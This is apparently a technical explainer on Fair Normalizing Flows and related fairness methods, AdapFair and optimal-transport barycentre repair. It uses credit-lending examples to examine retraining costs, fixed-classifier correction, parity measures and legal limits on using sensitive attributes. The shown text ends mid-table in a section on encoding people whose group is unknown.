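Observed data can't always determine the right matching either. Suppose a background factor u raises credit scores in group 0 and lowers them in group 1, so that x = u in group 0 and x = 2 − u in group 1. The reversed matching would then be the true counterfactual, but the distributions would be exactly the same as before, and a causal flow would still return the original matching. Credit scores seem unlikely to work this way, but that judgment relies on knowledge about credit rather than on the data.

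The choice of matching affects whether a classifier counts as counterfactually fair, meaning that it treats each person and their counterpart alike. De Lara and colleagues prove that for every classifier with demographic parity, some matching makes it counterfactually fair in this sense. They warn that companies could exploit this to make discriminatory classifiers look fair, and therefore argue that practitioners must be able to justify the matching they use. A classifier trained on FNF representations is always counterfactually fair under FNF's own matching, even if the encoders have reversed everyone's rank.

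## Why is joint training with the classifier costly to repeat?

A lender that uses Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) will probably have to retrain it as applicants, rules and products change. Huang, Tang and Chang argue in *AdapFair* that each retraining is expensive because FNF trains the encoders and the classifier together. They add that the method is impractical when the user cannot change the classifier, for instance because a vendor supplies it as a black box.

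A model may need retraining for three reasons. The data may drift, so that new applicants no longer resemble the old ones. A regulator may issue a new fairness rule, such as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2023 guidance on automated hiring tools. Or a lender may need a similar model for another product, such as mortgages after credit cards.

Their evidence on retraining cost is a table showing which parts of twelve earlier methods need retraining. For FNF it lists both the encoders and the classifier, but it gives no training times. In their drift experiments, they trained FNF on male patients and applied it unchanged to female patients, and did the same with people in Michigan and Alabama. FNF did badly, which is a good reason to retrain after a large shift, but these experiments don't measure the cost of retraining either.

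### What has to be redone

The answer depends on what has changed:

| Change | Density estimates | Encoders | Classifier | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' features drift | Refit | Retrain | Retrain | Recompute |
| Same features, but they predict the label differently | Keep | Can keep | Retrain | Keep if the encoders stay |
| Stricter limit on Δ | Keep | Retrain | Retrain | Recompute |
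| Switch to equalized odds | Refit for each group and label | Retrain | Retrain | Recompute |
| New label to predict | Keep | Can keep | Train a new one | Keep if the encoders stay |
| New group | Add one | Add one | Can keep if the old encoders stay | Recompute |

Retraining the encoders usually means searching for the fairness weight γ again. No formula links γ to the resulting statistical distance Δ, so a producer who needs Δ below, say, 0.3 has to train with several values of γ and check which achieves it.

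The error rate of a deployed classifier is a poor guide to whether the certificate still holds. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of 428 features had clearly shifted between the earlier and later parts of the data, but the shift did not consistently make fraud detection worse. A team that retrains only when errors rise would not have retrained, even though density estimates fitted to the earlier part would have been out of date.

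Whether such a shift makes a representation less fair depends on how it affects each group. In the credit score example, f₀ leaves scores unchanged and f₁ subtracts 2. If everyone's score rises by 0.3, the two latent distributions move together and Δ stays at 0, but if only group 1's scores rise by 0.3, Δ becomes 0.119.

### Why the old classifier no longer fits

Training the encoders from scratch produces a new latent space, even on the same data. Applying the same extra invertible function to both encoders' outputs divides q₀ and q₁ by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same, and so do the matching loss and Δ. The classification loss doesn't determine which latent space is learned either, because the classifier is trained at the same time and can adapt to the extra function.

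For example, these two pairs of encoders are equally good:

f₀(x) = x and f₁(x) = x − 2

f₀(x) = x + 5 and f₁(x) = x + 3

With the first pair, a bank that approves everyone with z above 0 accepts half of each group. If the bank retrains and gets the second pair, the encoded scores have mean 5 and the same rule accepts almost everyone.

Starting from the old encoders instead of random ones reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose group 1's mean score has risen from 2 to 2.3, and the lender continues training from the first pair with γ = 1. The loss pulls both groups equally, so they meet halfway:

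f₀(x) = x + 0.15 and f₁(x) = x − 2.15

The bank's old rule now approves 56% of each group instead of 50%.

Retraining also creates a privacy risk. If the lender encodes an existing customer again, z rises by 0.15 for a member of group 0 and falls by 0.15 for a member of group 1. Anyone who has both versions can tell the customer's group with certainty, even though neither version alone reveals anything about it. To prevent this, the lender would have to encode each person only once or ensure that nobody can link the old and new records.

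The claim that FNF is impractical with a fixed classifier is a little too strong. A producer can run every z backwards through f₀:

x′ = f₀⁻¹(fₐ(x))

This leaves members of group 0 as they were and replaces members of group 1 with their counterparts in group 0. The last step is the same for everyone, so Δ doesn't change. The result is an ordinary record with an income and an age, which an existing classifier can take as input. FNF's renaming of cells for categorical data already works this way, since group 0 keeps its cell names. But FNF doesn't train its encoders with that classifier, so the predictions may be poor. *AdapFair* instead trains flows using the fixed classifier.

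### The computing bill

Balunović and colleagues ran all their experiments on a desktop computer with one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. Their training times make it possible to work out the cost. The last column assumes five values of γ and five random seeds, as in their main experiments:

| Dataset | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | One model | 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 60 | 1 | 1 minute | 25 minutes |
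| Law School | 100 | 5 | 8 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Health | 80 | 30 | 40 minutes | 17 hours |

Training all 25 Health models uses about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity if the graphics card draws 250 watts throughout. A lender wouldn't need five seeds for every setting, and one that already knew its γ could retrain in 40 minutes. The two categorical datasets have no flow encoders to train. The training times appear to leave out fitting the density estimates, but the models for those are small too. Recomputing the certificate only requires running the records of a few thousand people per group through the trained encoders.

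The classifier accounts for very little of the computation in joint training. In *AdapFair*'s tests on tabular data, it has two hidden layers of 20 units. With the six Crime features, it has about 600 parameters, compared with roughly 30,000 in the two flows. Leaving the classifier unchanged would save almost no computing time, because the flows would still need training. The saving could matter for a model such as DenseNet-201, an image classifier with 20 million parameters that *AdapFair* also tests, but the objection about computing time is weak for the datasets in the FNF experiments.

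### Testing and approving a new model

The larger costs come after training. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) include the costs of having experts deploy and maintain a model, collecting and cleaning data, and the risk that a new model brings. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) also lists engineering effort and operational risk alongside computing.

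Regol and colleagues weigh these costs against the cost of keeping an outdated model. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one wrong prediction and N the number of predictions per period. The ratio

α = c / (eN)

is the reduction in the error rate, sustained for one period, that would pay for a retraining. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 lending decisions a month, a wrong one costs it $100, and testing and approving a new model costs $20,000. Then α is 0.02. Retraining pays if it lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points for a month, or by about 0.17 points for a year. If the only cost were a dollar of computing time, a single avoided error would pay for a hundred retrainings.

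They also prove an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Over T periods, the best schedule has at most

T − √(α/L)

retrainings, where L is the most by which the error rates of two successive models can differ. If L is 0.001 and the bank plans for 12 months, it should retrain at most seven times. If approval cost $150,000 instead, the limit would be below zero and the bank shouldn't retrain that year at all.

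This calculation counts only prediction errors. A model that is still accurate but has become unfair would never trigger retraining, so a lender would have to put a price on unfairness or set a limit on it.

Retraining the encoders also creates work for the data consumers. FNF trains its encoders with a stand-in classifier, and each consumer builds its own. If the lender supplies 20 firms and retrains its encoders, all 20 have to retrain and retest their classifiers. The lender uses 40 minutes of computing time, but the firms do most of the work. Their work is a much better argument against frequent retraining than the computing time.

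Consumers can handle some changes without new encoders. Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining after an alarm, in 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network traffic and LendingClub loans. If the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the choice of policy changed accuracy after the drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. If the model instead made a small update after every new record, no policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. A bank could update its classifier this way without changing the latent space. But Dasari used a linear model that received the true label immediately, whereas a loan can take years to default. Updating the classifier also can't realign two groups that have drifted apart in the latent space.

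### More groups

FNF needs a density estimate and a flow for every group. Sinigaglia and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation when the attribute has many values, though they give no timings. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups. If the producer compared every group with every other, each record would pass through 40 flows instead of 2, and training a model on a dataset the size of Health would take about 13 hours rather than 40 minutes.

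The shortage of data is a harder problem than the extra computing. Split into 40 equal groups, the Health dataset's roughly 140,000 training records would give 3,500 per group. Crime would have only 32 communities per group, far too few to estimate a density over six features.

FairNF, which Cerrato and co-authors introduced in *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* (2022), avoids a separate network for each group. It needs only two flows, however many groups there are. One maps everyone to a normal distribution, and the other does the same for a chosen "pivot" group. Running a person's data forwards through the first flow and backwards through the second translates it into the pivot group's feature space. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) explains that any group can be the pivot.

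Avoiding this retraining means giving up the guarantee. The basic version applies the same invertible function to everyone, and such a function can't change the statistical distance between groups, so Δ would stay at 0.683 for the original credit scores. The later paper therefore also describes a version that trains one latent dimension to hold as much of the group information as possible, then removes that dimension. In the 2024 comparison by Cerrato and colleagues, a flow method of this kind still leaked the sensitive attribute.

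A conditional flow would keep more of what FNF offers. The producer could use a single network but give it the group a as an extra input, so that a coupling layer becomes

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁, a)) + t(x₁, a)

Each group still has its own invertible encoder, and the change-of-variables formula still applies. Small groups could benefit from patterns the network learns on large ones. But the producer would still need a density estimate for every group, and Balunović and colleagues did not test this design.

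*Distribution-Conditioned Transport* (Fishman, Gowri and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to summarise a sample from each group as a short list of numbers. A second network uses the summaries of two groups to move points from one to the other. After training on many groups, the model can handle a new one from a sample alone. In principle, it would also handle drift, since it can treat a group whose data have drifted as a new distribution.

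The idea was tested on biological data, such as cells from different experimental batches. It works only for new groups that resemble those in training, and a lender with two or five groups has very few examples to learn from. The framework also allows non-invertible networks, which would not provide the exact densities that FNF's certificate requires.

### More features

A flow can't compress its input, so every step of the image generator in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) works on data as large as the original image. A 64 × 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, compared with the nine features that Balunović and colleagues kept for the Health dataset.

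Recent work on images gives an idea of the cost:

- Training a flow on 64 × 64 images took six to seven days on eight GPUs in *Flowing Backwards* (2025). That is at least 48 GPU-days, about 1,700 times the 40 minutes for a Health model.
- *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used 8 GPUs for 64 × 64 images and 32 GPUs for 128 × 128 images, which contain four times as many numbers.
- Flow matching, the newer training method, took about 28 hours on a single GPU for the small CIFAR-10 images and 260 hours for 256 × 256 images in *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026).

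These models were trained on very large image collections to generate realistic pictures, so a fair encoder might need less training. But if it needed anywhere near as much computation, most organisations couldn't repeat the search over γ after every shift in the data. Keeping the classifier fixed wouldn't help much, because training the flows takes most of the computation.

Image researchers often compress the data first, as in *STARFlow* (2025). The 256 × 256 models in *Flowing Backwards* used compressed images and took eight to nine days to train, only about a third longer than the 64 × 64 models, although the images have 16 times as many pixels. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026), which deals with molecules, avoids compression because it makes the computed density of the original input inexact.

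That drawback matters less for fairness. The producer could compress every record x into a shorter list u, using the same network for both groups, then estimate each group's density over u and train the flows on u. The certificate limits what an adversary can learn from z, and z depends only on u, so the exact density of x is unnecessary. However, the producer could no longer recover the exact original record from z, and the compression might discard details that a later task needs.

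### Reusing the encoders

At γ = 1, the loss contains no classifier, so there is no joint training to repeat. The producer trains the encoders once, and consumers can build and replace their own classifiers. At lower values of γ, the loss includes a classifier, but the producer can discard it after training and publish the representations for other tasks.

Balunović and colleagues tested such reuse on the Health data. They trained encoders to preserve the Charlson index, then trained new classifiers on the same representations to predict a patient's primary condition, which they had removed from the input. The encoders reduced Δ from 0.99 to 0.31, and this limit applies to every new classifier. Accuracy stayed at 73.8% for a miscellaneous category of conditions and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% for a category of metabolic conditions.

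These results are encouraging but cover only two tasks from the same medical records. Balunović and colleagues also give no baseline, such as always predicting the more common answer, so accuracy may have stayed at 73.8% partly because there was little to lose.

They argue that reuse works because invertible encoders preserve all the information in the input. But only someone who knows which encoder produced a given z can recover it, and consumers are not supposed to know. In the four-cluster example, the label is 1 when both features have the same sign, and the ideal solution flips the sign of both features for group 1. If a consumer wants to predict whether the original first feature is positive, the answer at z = (3, 3) is yes for everyone from group 0 and no for nearly everyone from group 1. With equally large groups, no classifier can do much better than chance. Adding 6 to group 1's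 second feature instead would have allowed almost perfect predictions on this task, though it ruins the original one.

Sinigaglia and colleagues distinguish general representations, which should serve many tasks, from specialised ones, which keep only what one task needs. They argue that FNF aims for general representations but that its classification loss pushes it towards specialised ones. They also suggest that this could bring back information about the group and weaken the fairness guarantee. That concern is less convincing, because the producer computes the certificate after training, and any such information would show up as a larger Δ.

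They conclude that transferability may not be worth the loss of accuracy when retraining takes little time. This is persuasive for a hospital that builds one classifier on tables like Health, since another 40 minutes of training might recover the 2.3 points lost on metabolic conditions. A producer with 20 independent consumers has more reason to accept that loss, because it could keep the same encoders and let each consumer train its own classifier, as long as the groups' data have not diverged.

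## Can the flows be retrained while the classifier stays fixed?

Yes, the method in *AdapFair* puts flows in front of an existing classifier and trains only the flows. Because this training only makes that classifier's outputs similar across groups, other people may still be able to recover the sensitive attribute from the transformed records.

### Training flows for an existing classifier

Let f be a trained classifier that turns a record into a score between 0 and 1, such as an estimated probability of repayment. When the sensitive attribute is available, AdapFair trains one flow per group, T₀ and T₁. Each flow turns a record into another record with the same features, which f can read as usual. Training minimises

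λ · L_clf + (1 − λ) · W

L_clf measures how badly f predicts the labels from the transformed records, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores. A higher λ puts more weight on accuracy, unlike γ in Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF), where a higher value puts more weight on fairness.

In the credit example, the scores have mean 0 in group 0, mean 2 in group 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Suppose an existing classifier approves everyone above 1, which is 16% of group 0 and 84% of group 1. Many pairs of flows would equalise these rates, including these three:

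| T₀(x) | T₁(x) | Approved in each group |
|---|---|---|
| x | x − 2 | 16% |
| x + 1 | x − 1 | 50% |
| x + 2 | x | 84% |

FNF's loss at γ = 1 does not favour any of these pairs. In AdapFair, L_clf favours the pair that best suits the existing classifier, probably the second pair if half of all applicants repay.

An earlier paper, *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), also corrects a fixed classifier through its inputs. It changes the input distribution of the disadvantaged group only, and this reduced the disparity on real datasets with little effect on accuracy.

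### Parity at every threshold

A classifier can approve both groups at the same rate with one cut-off and at very different rates with another. Suppose there are two applicants in each group, with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 in group 0 and 0.3 and 0.9 in group 1. A bank with a cut-off of 0.5 approves one applicant from each group. If it raises the cut-off to 0.85, it approves one applicant from group 1 and none from group 0.

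*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proposed strong demographic parity, which requires the two groups to have identical score distributions, so that each group has the same approval rate at every cut-off.

They measure departures from it with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. When the groups are the same size, we can calculate it by sorting each group's scores, pairing them in order, and averaging the differences between the pairs. Here the pairs are 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.8 with 0.9, so the distance is 0.1.

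Jiang and colleagues prove that this distance equals the demographic parity distance averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. In the example, the approval rates differ by 0.5 for cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.8 to 0.9, and are equal elsewhere. The average is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Correcting the disparity at one cut-off can increase it at others. On the Adult census data, Jiang and colleagues formed four groups by race and sex, averaged the gap between each pair of groups over all cut-offs, and summed these averages. The total was 0.806 for ordinary logistic regression. A standard correction aimed at the 0.5 cut-off reduced the disparity there but raised the total to 1.058.

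However, a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small gap in approval rates at the cut-off a bank uses. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.51 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.49, the distance is only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves all of group 0 and none of group 1. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes two measures of parity. The area between the groups' density curves is twice the statistical distance Δ and would be 2 here, its maximum. The area between their cumulative curves is the Wasserstein-1 distance, so it would be 0.02. Anyone who trains flows with AdapFair should therefore also check the gap at the cut-off in use.

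### Computing the distance and its gradient

AdapFair squares the differences between scores, so the distance in the two-applicant example is 0.01 rather than 0.1. The square root of this distance is at least the Wasserstein-1 distance, so it is still an upper bound on the average gap.

Instead of sorting, the algorithm lists the squared difference between every score in group 0 and every score in group 1:

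| | 0.3 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

It then searches for a transport plan, which specifies how much of each group 0 score to send to each group 1 score. The plan with the lowest average cost, 0.01, uses only the two diagonal cells.

Finding the optimal plan exactly is slow for large tables. The Sinkhorn approximation adds a small reward for spreading each score over several partners, which makes the problem smooth and gives it a single solution that standard methods find quickly. A larger value of the parameter ε means less spreading. In the example, raising ε from 10 to 20 reduces the weight off the diagonal from 2.7% to less than 0.1%, and the transport cost from 0.020 to 0.0103. AdapFair uses the "sharp" version of the approximation, which excludes the reward from the final transport cost and so comes closer to the true distance.

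To update the flows, the program multiplies three quantities: how the loss changes with a person's score, how the score changes with the record that f receives, and how that record changes with the flow's parameters. *AdapFair* gives a formula for the first. The formula accounts for changes in both the costs in the table and the best plan when a score moves, so the program doesn't have to trace the gradient back through every step of the Sinkhorn solver.

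The Sinkhorn approximation is unnecessary for a classifier with two classes, because sorting gives the exact distance. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a training step with sorting took about 0.02 seconds. A full table of differences for the Health training data would have about 4.5 billion entries, so a program would have to work in batches. The approximation is more useful for classifiers with several classes, because each person's score is a list of numbers and there is no single order to sort the lists in.

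The second of the three quantities limits which classifiers the method can correct. Huang and colleagues call f a black box because they don't look inside it or change it, but they assume that it returns gradients. A commercial scoring service may return only a decision or a score. A decision tree has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so its gradient can't be used to train the flows. A producer could estimate gradients by changing one feature at a time and measuring how the score changes. With 11 features, this would take 12 queries per record, or about 1.7 million for one pass through the Health training data.

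### Is the Wasserstein distance better than KL divergence?

Huang and colleagues argue that the Wasserstein distance makes training more stable than FNF's loss, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They say that KL divergence requires the distributions to overlap and is very sensitive to their tails.

In the credit example, if f₁ subtracts b, the KL loss and the squared Wasserstein distance between the encoded scores are both (2 − b)², so the choice makes no difference. If the standard deviation were 0.1 in both groups, the KL loss would be 100(2 − b)², while the Wasserstein loss would be unchanged. With the KL loss, a step size of 0.1, which previously moved b a fifth of the way to 2, would then move it from 0 to 40. This supports the claim about stability, although a smaller step size or rescaled features would also prevent the overshoot.

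The argument about overlap is correct in general, but it is a weaker objection to FNF. If one group's scores lie between 0 and 0.4 and the other's between 0.6 and 1, the KL divergence stays infinite until the groups overlap completely, while the Wasserstein distance falls steadily as they move closer. FNF's density estimates, however, are often mixtures of normal distributions, which are above zero everywhere, so the loss can become very large but remains finite.

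More importantly, the Wasserstein distance needs only samples, so a producer can skip density estimation. But the producer then loses the upper bound on Δ that the KL loss provides.

The experiments don't show which loss is better. A variant of FNF that also keeps the classifier fixed usually did worse than AdapFair, but FNF matches the groups' whole records, while AdapFair matches only their scores, which is much easier. A fair test would apply both losses to the scores.

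### What the experiments found

The first version of *AdapFair* appeared in September 2024 and a revision in August 2025. The 2024 experiments cover the Crime, Law School and Health datasets, artificial data and a set of skin images. Besides demographic parity, they test equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people with a positive label. A producer can meet this requirement by keeping the classifier and comparing only the scores of people with that label.

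The table gives the best accuracy each method achieved with an equal opportunity gap below 0.1. If no setting met that limit, it gives the setting with the smallest gap. The gaps are in brackets:

| Dataset | FNF | FNF, fixed classifier | AdapFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 75.8% (0.089) | 64.5% (0.072) | 76.3% (0.097) |
| Law School | 86.6% (0.067) | 83.9% (0.085) | 86.0% (0.092) |
| Health | 74.6% (0.135) | 73.3% (0.083) | 77.0% (0.096) |

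AdapFair did about as well as FNF on Crime and Law School, where the differences are well within the variation between runs. On Health, AdapFair met the limit but FNF did not. For equalized odds, with a limit of 0.15, AdapFair was 1.4 points more accurate than FNF on Crime and 1.1 points less accurate on Law School. These results suggest that keeping the classifier fixed need not reduce accuracy much. However, simply freezing the classifier in FNF reduced accuracy on Crime by 11 points.

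To test drift, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial data with two features and then moved the data. The fixed-classifier methods had to make the old classifier work on the new data, while FNF trained a new one:

| Method | Original data: accuracy | Gap | Shifted data: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNF | 90.4% | 0.106 | 76.3% | 0.110 |
| FNF, fixed classifier | 89.9% | 0.088 | 73.7% | 0.124 |
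| Adjusting the scores | 87.4% | 0.096 | 61.3% | 0.000 |
| AdapFair | 88.7% | 0.084 | 89.1% | 0.076 |

AdapFair seems far better here, but the test is very artificial. The shift added exactly 10 to both features of every cluster and made the features more correlated. This moved all the data far from where the old classifier was trained, but subtracting 10 from each feature would undo most of the damage without any flow. FNF's poor result is also suspicious, since an ordinary classifier trained on the shifted data was 91.9% accurate, almost the same as before the shift. FNF probably had trouble training on unscaled features.

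A second test applied a classifier trained on male patients in the Health data to female patients. AdapFair performed almost as well with this classifier as with one trained on women. The test is more realistic than the first but easier, because the share of positive labels in each age group differed by less than 2 percentage points between men and women.

All these tests used labelled records from the new population, because L_clf needs them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method is valuable where the new population lacks labels, but without labels a producer could train only on the Wasserstein term, which could make the scores equal but useless. A lender that moves into mortgages may wait years for its first defaults. Once it has enough labels to train two flows, it could usually train a small new classifier too.

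The skin-image experiment is closer to the case the method was designed for. The classifier, a large image network called DenseNet-201, predicted whether a lesion was a common mole, with 74.9% accuracy before the correction.

| Sensitive attribute | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.171 | 0.047 | 74.8% |
| Sex | 0.117 | 0.062 | 75.9% |
| Age | 0.310 | 0.035 | 66.0% |

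Base rates explain much of the difference. In the test data, the share of lesions that are common moles differs by less than a percentage point between the sexes, but it is 62% for patients under 60 and 19% for older ones. By Zhao and Gordon's inequality, a classifier with a gap of 0.035 between these age groups must have an average error rate of at least 20%. Demographic parity is also a poor goal here, since a doctor would want the diagnosis to reflect that older patients' lesions are less often harmless moles.

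Huang and colleagues give no running times here either. In ordinary training, a network's output, the gradients for its inputs and the gradients for its parameters each take roughly the same time to compute. AdapFair skips only the classifier's parameter gradients, so even with a large classifier, each step still takes about two-thirds of the classifier's usual training time, plus the time for the flows. Keeping the classifier fixed may save more in testing and approval, if a regulator or vendor treats it as unchanged. But the flows can change the decision for any person, so a careful reviewer would want to test the whole system again.

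AdapFair's loss doesn't require a flow, because it never uses the densities or inverses. Huang and colleagues chose flows because an invertible function can't merge different records and so loses no information. When they tried ordinary networks, the results depended heavily on depth and width. A well-tuned ordinary network matched the flows on the artificial data, but its performance fell faster when the data shifted slightly.

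### Adjusting the scores instead

If a producer only needs to equalise one classifier's decisions, it can change the scores instead of the records. Jiang and colleagues find each person's percentile within their own group and replace their score with the score at that percentile in a shared distribution. In the two-applicant example, 0.2 and 0.3 could both become 0.25, and 0.8 and 0.9 could both become 0.85. All groups then have the same approval rate at every cut-off.

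They use a Wasserstein barycentre as the common distribution, which has the smallest average distance to the groups' score distributions, weighted by group size. They prove that moving scores to this distribution changes the fewest decisions, averaged over cut-offs, of any method that reaches strong demographic parity. In the example, each score moves by 0.05, so 5% of decisions change on average.

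On Adult, this reduced the total gap from 0.806 to 0.042, while the error rate at a cut-off of 0.5 rose from 14.2% to 17.4%. The method needs no gradients or labels and almost no computing time. It also keeps the order of people within each group, apart from ties, whereas AdapFair's flows can change that order.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier with the Wasserstein distance as a penalty. On Crime, with eight groups, its error rate was 31.3% and its gap at a cut-off of 0.5 was zero. About 30% of communities had the positive label, so the classifier may have given every community the same answer. A classifier can easily achieve a low Wasserstein distance that way, so the distance has to be read alongside accuracy.

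Score adjustment failed on the shifted artificial data because it can't repair a bad ranking. AdapFair can, since its flows learn from the new labels. A lender whose classifier still ranks applicants well has little reason to train flows, because AdapFair was only 1.3 points more accurate than score adjustment on the original artificial data.

Several recent methods also correct a model's outputs without changing the model. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) recommends this where governance, cost or response time makes retraining impractical. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates group-specific cut-offs, chosen because they work with any classifier already in use, in eight settings. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies output correction to closed language models. One of its techniques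 estimates the probability of each combination of group and label for a person, then uses linear programming to find a simple decision rule based on those probabilities. *CAFP* (2026) averages a model's predictions over counterfactual versions of a person's record. Unlike AdapFair, these methods can work with models that provide no gradients.

### Who can still recover the attribute?

AdapFair does not remove differences between the groups that have no effect on its classifier's scores. In the earlier example with four clusters, suppose an existing classifier scores people by whether their two features have the same sign. The groups already have the same score distribution, so the Wasserstein loss is zero and minimizing it does not change the flows. But anyone who sees the transformed records can still infer the group from the sign of the second feature, with only about one error in 740 cases.

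A producer who publishes such records for other firms to use therefore hides almost nothing. AdapFair suits an organisation that makes its own decisions and keeps the records to itself.

The narrower aim makes fairness easier to check. The producer knows the classifier, so it can measure the gap on people whose data wasn't used to train the flows. With about 3,500 people per group, the measured gap is within 0.05 of the true gap with 95% confidence. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on cumulative distributions, shows that this holds for all cut-offs at once. Unlike FNF's certificate, this check requires no density estimates.

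### Moving both groups to a barycentre

A producer can keep the classifier fixed and also hide the attribute by moving the records themselves to a common distribution. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) does this by moving each group's features to the Wasserstein barycentre of the two groups' distributions. If the groups in the credit example are equally large, the barycentre is a normal distribution with mean 1, so everyone in group 0 gains a point and everyone in group 1 loses one. The groups then have identical distributions, so every classifier satisfies demographic parity, including an existing one.

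They also prove a limit on the lost accuracy. It compares the best classifier on the repaired records with the best one on the original records and the sensitive attribute. The increase in the error rate is at most

2√2 · K · √(average squared distance moved)

where K is the most by which the probability of a positive label can change when the features move by one unit. If an extra point of credit score changes the probability of repayment by at most 0.05, the limit is 14 percentage points, because everyone moves by one point. The actual loss may be much smaller. But the limit doesn't cover a classifier that the producer keeps unchanged, and Huang and colleagues object that choosing the transformation without regard to the classifier can change the data too much and lose an unpredictable amount of accuracy.

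One response is to move people only part of the way. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) shows, for scores, that moving both groups a given fraction of the way to the barycentre reduces the Wasserstein-1 distance by the same fraction. The statistical distance Δ may not fall at all. Suppose group 0 is spread evenly between 2 and 3 and group 1 between −3 and −2. After both groups move 80% of the way, group 0 lies between 0 and 1 and group 1 between −1 and 0. The Wasserstein distance has fallen from 5 to 1, but Δ is still 1, so anyone can still tell the groups apart.

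Del Barrio and colleagues therefore suggest randomly moving each person either all the way or not at all. If the probability of moving is 80%, Δ is at most 0.2. This protects the attribute much better but, like FNF's coin toss between matchings, can lead to different decisions for identical records.

Another difficulty is that one person in a real sample may have to move to more than one point. Suppose group 0 has one person, at 0, and group 1 has two, at 2 and 4. If both groups have equal weight, the barycentre has two points, 1 and 2. Each member of group 1 moves to one of them, but the one member of group 0 has to move to both. Putting that person at the average, 1.5, would reveal the group. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split the person into two records with half the weight each. This gives both groups the same distribution, but a bank could then approve one of the person's records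 and reject the other.

The transport plan also covers only people in the sample, so a producer needs a rule for new applicants. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) supplies one by interpolating between the moves in the sample. A flow can transform any record, so it doesn't need such a rule. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) compares newer ways to compute barycentres, including one based on normalizing flows, on several of the datasets used to test FNF. The paper also tests a barycentre of features and labels together, which takes labels into account when moving records, much as the classification loss does in FNF.

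## What happens when the sensitive attribute is missing at deployment?

Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) can't encode a person whose group is unknown. The representation is z = fₐ(x), where a is the person's group, so the producer needs to know a to choose the encoder. In the credit score example, f₀ leaves scores unchanged and f₁ subtracts 2, so a score of 1.5 becomes 1.5 for a member of group 0 and −0.5 for a member of group 1.

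With FNF, the producer needs the sensitive attribute for a sample of past records, to estimate p₀ and p₁ and fit the encoders, and then for every new person at deployment. A lender might have the attribute for training but not for deployment, for example because some past customers answered a survey.

### Why the attribute may be missing or off limits

Some organisations never ask for the sensitive attribute. *AdapFair* lists privacy concerns, the cost of collection and incomplete records as reasons. Sinigaglia and colleagues object that FNF conflicts with privacy goals because it requires the producer to collect the attribute from everyone in order to hide it.

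US law limits how lenders collect and use sensitive attributes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally bars lenders from collecting race or ethnicity except for mortgages. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note an exception in *Fairness Under Unawareness*: lenders may ask applicants to volunteer their group if they use the answers only to check compliance. A lender could therefore use the answers to test its encoders, but not to choose which encoder to apply to an applicant.

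Choosing an encoder by sex is explicit disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If x were a test score, f₁(x) = x − 2 would appear to be such an adjustment.

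In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and some other characteristics, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It does not list sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process the data covered by Article 9 where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the permission to other AI systems. The deletion rule suits a system that uses race only in training much better than one that needs the race of every new applicant.

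The objection to FNF is strongest when the sensitive attribute is race. Age is the sensitive attribute in the Health dataset, and a hospital normally knows its patients' ages, but a credit card company doesn't know its applicants' race and usually isn't allowed to ask.

### Encoding people anyway

The simplest fallback is for the lender to use one encoder, either f₀ or f₁, for all applicants. The statistical distance Δ between the two groups' distributions then remains 0.683, and the best adversary's balanced accuracy remains 84.1%.

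Another fallback is to guess the group from the score. The best guess is group 1 for any score above 1, which is right for 84.1% of each group. The lender then applies the encoder for the guessed group, so scores up to 1 stay the same and higher scores lose 2 points:

| Score x | Guessed group | Encoded score z | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | Below 0 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
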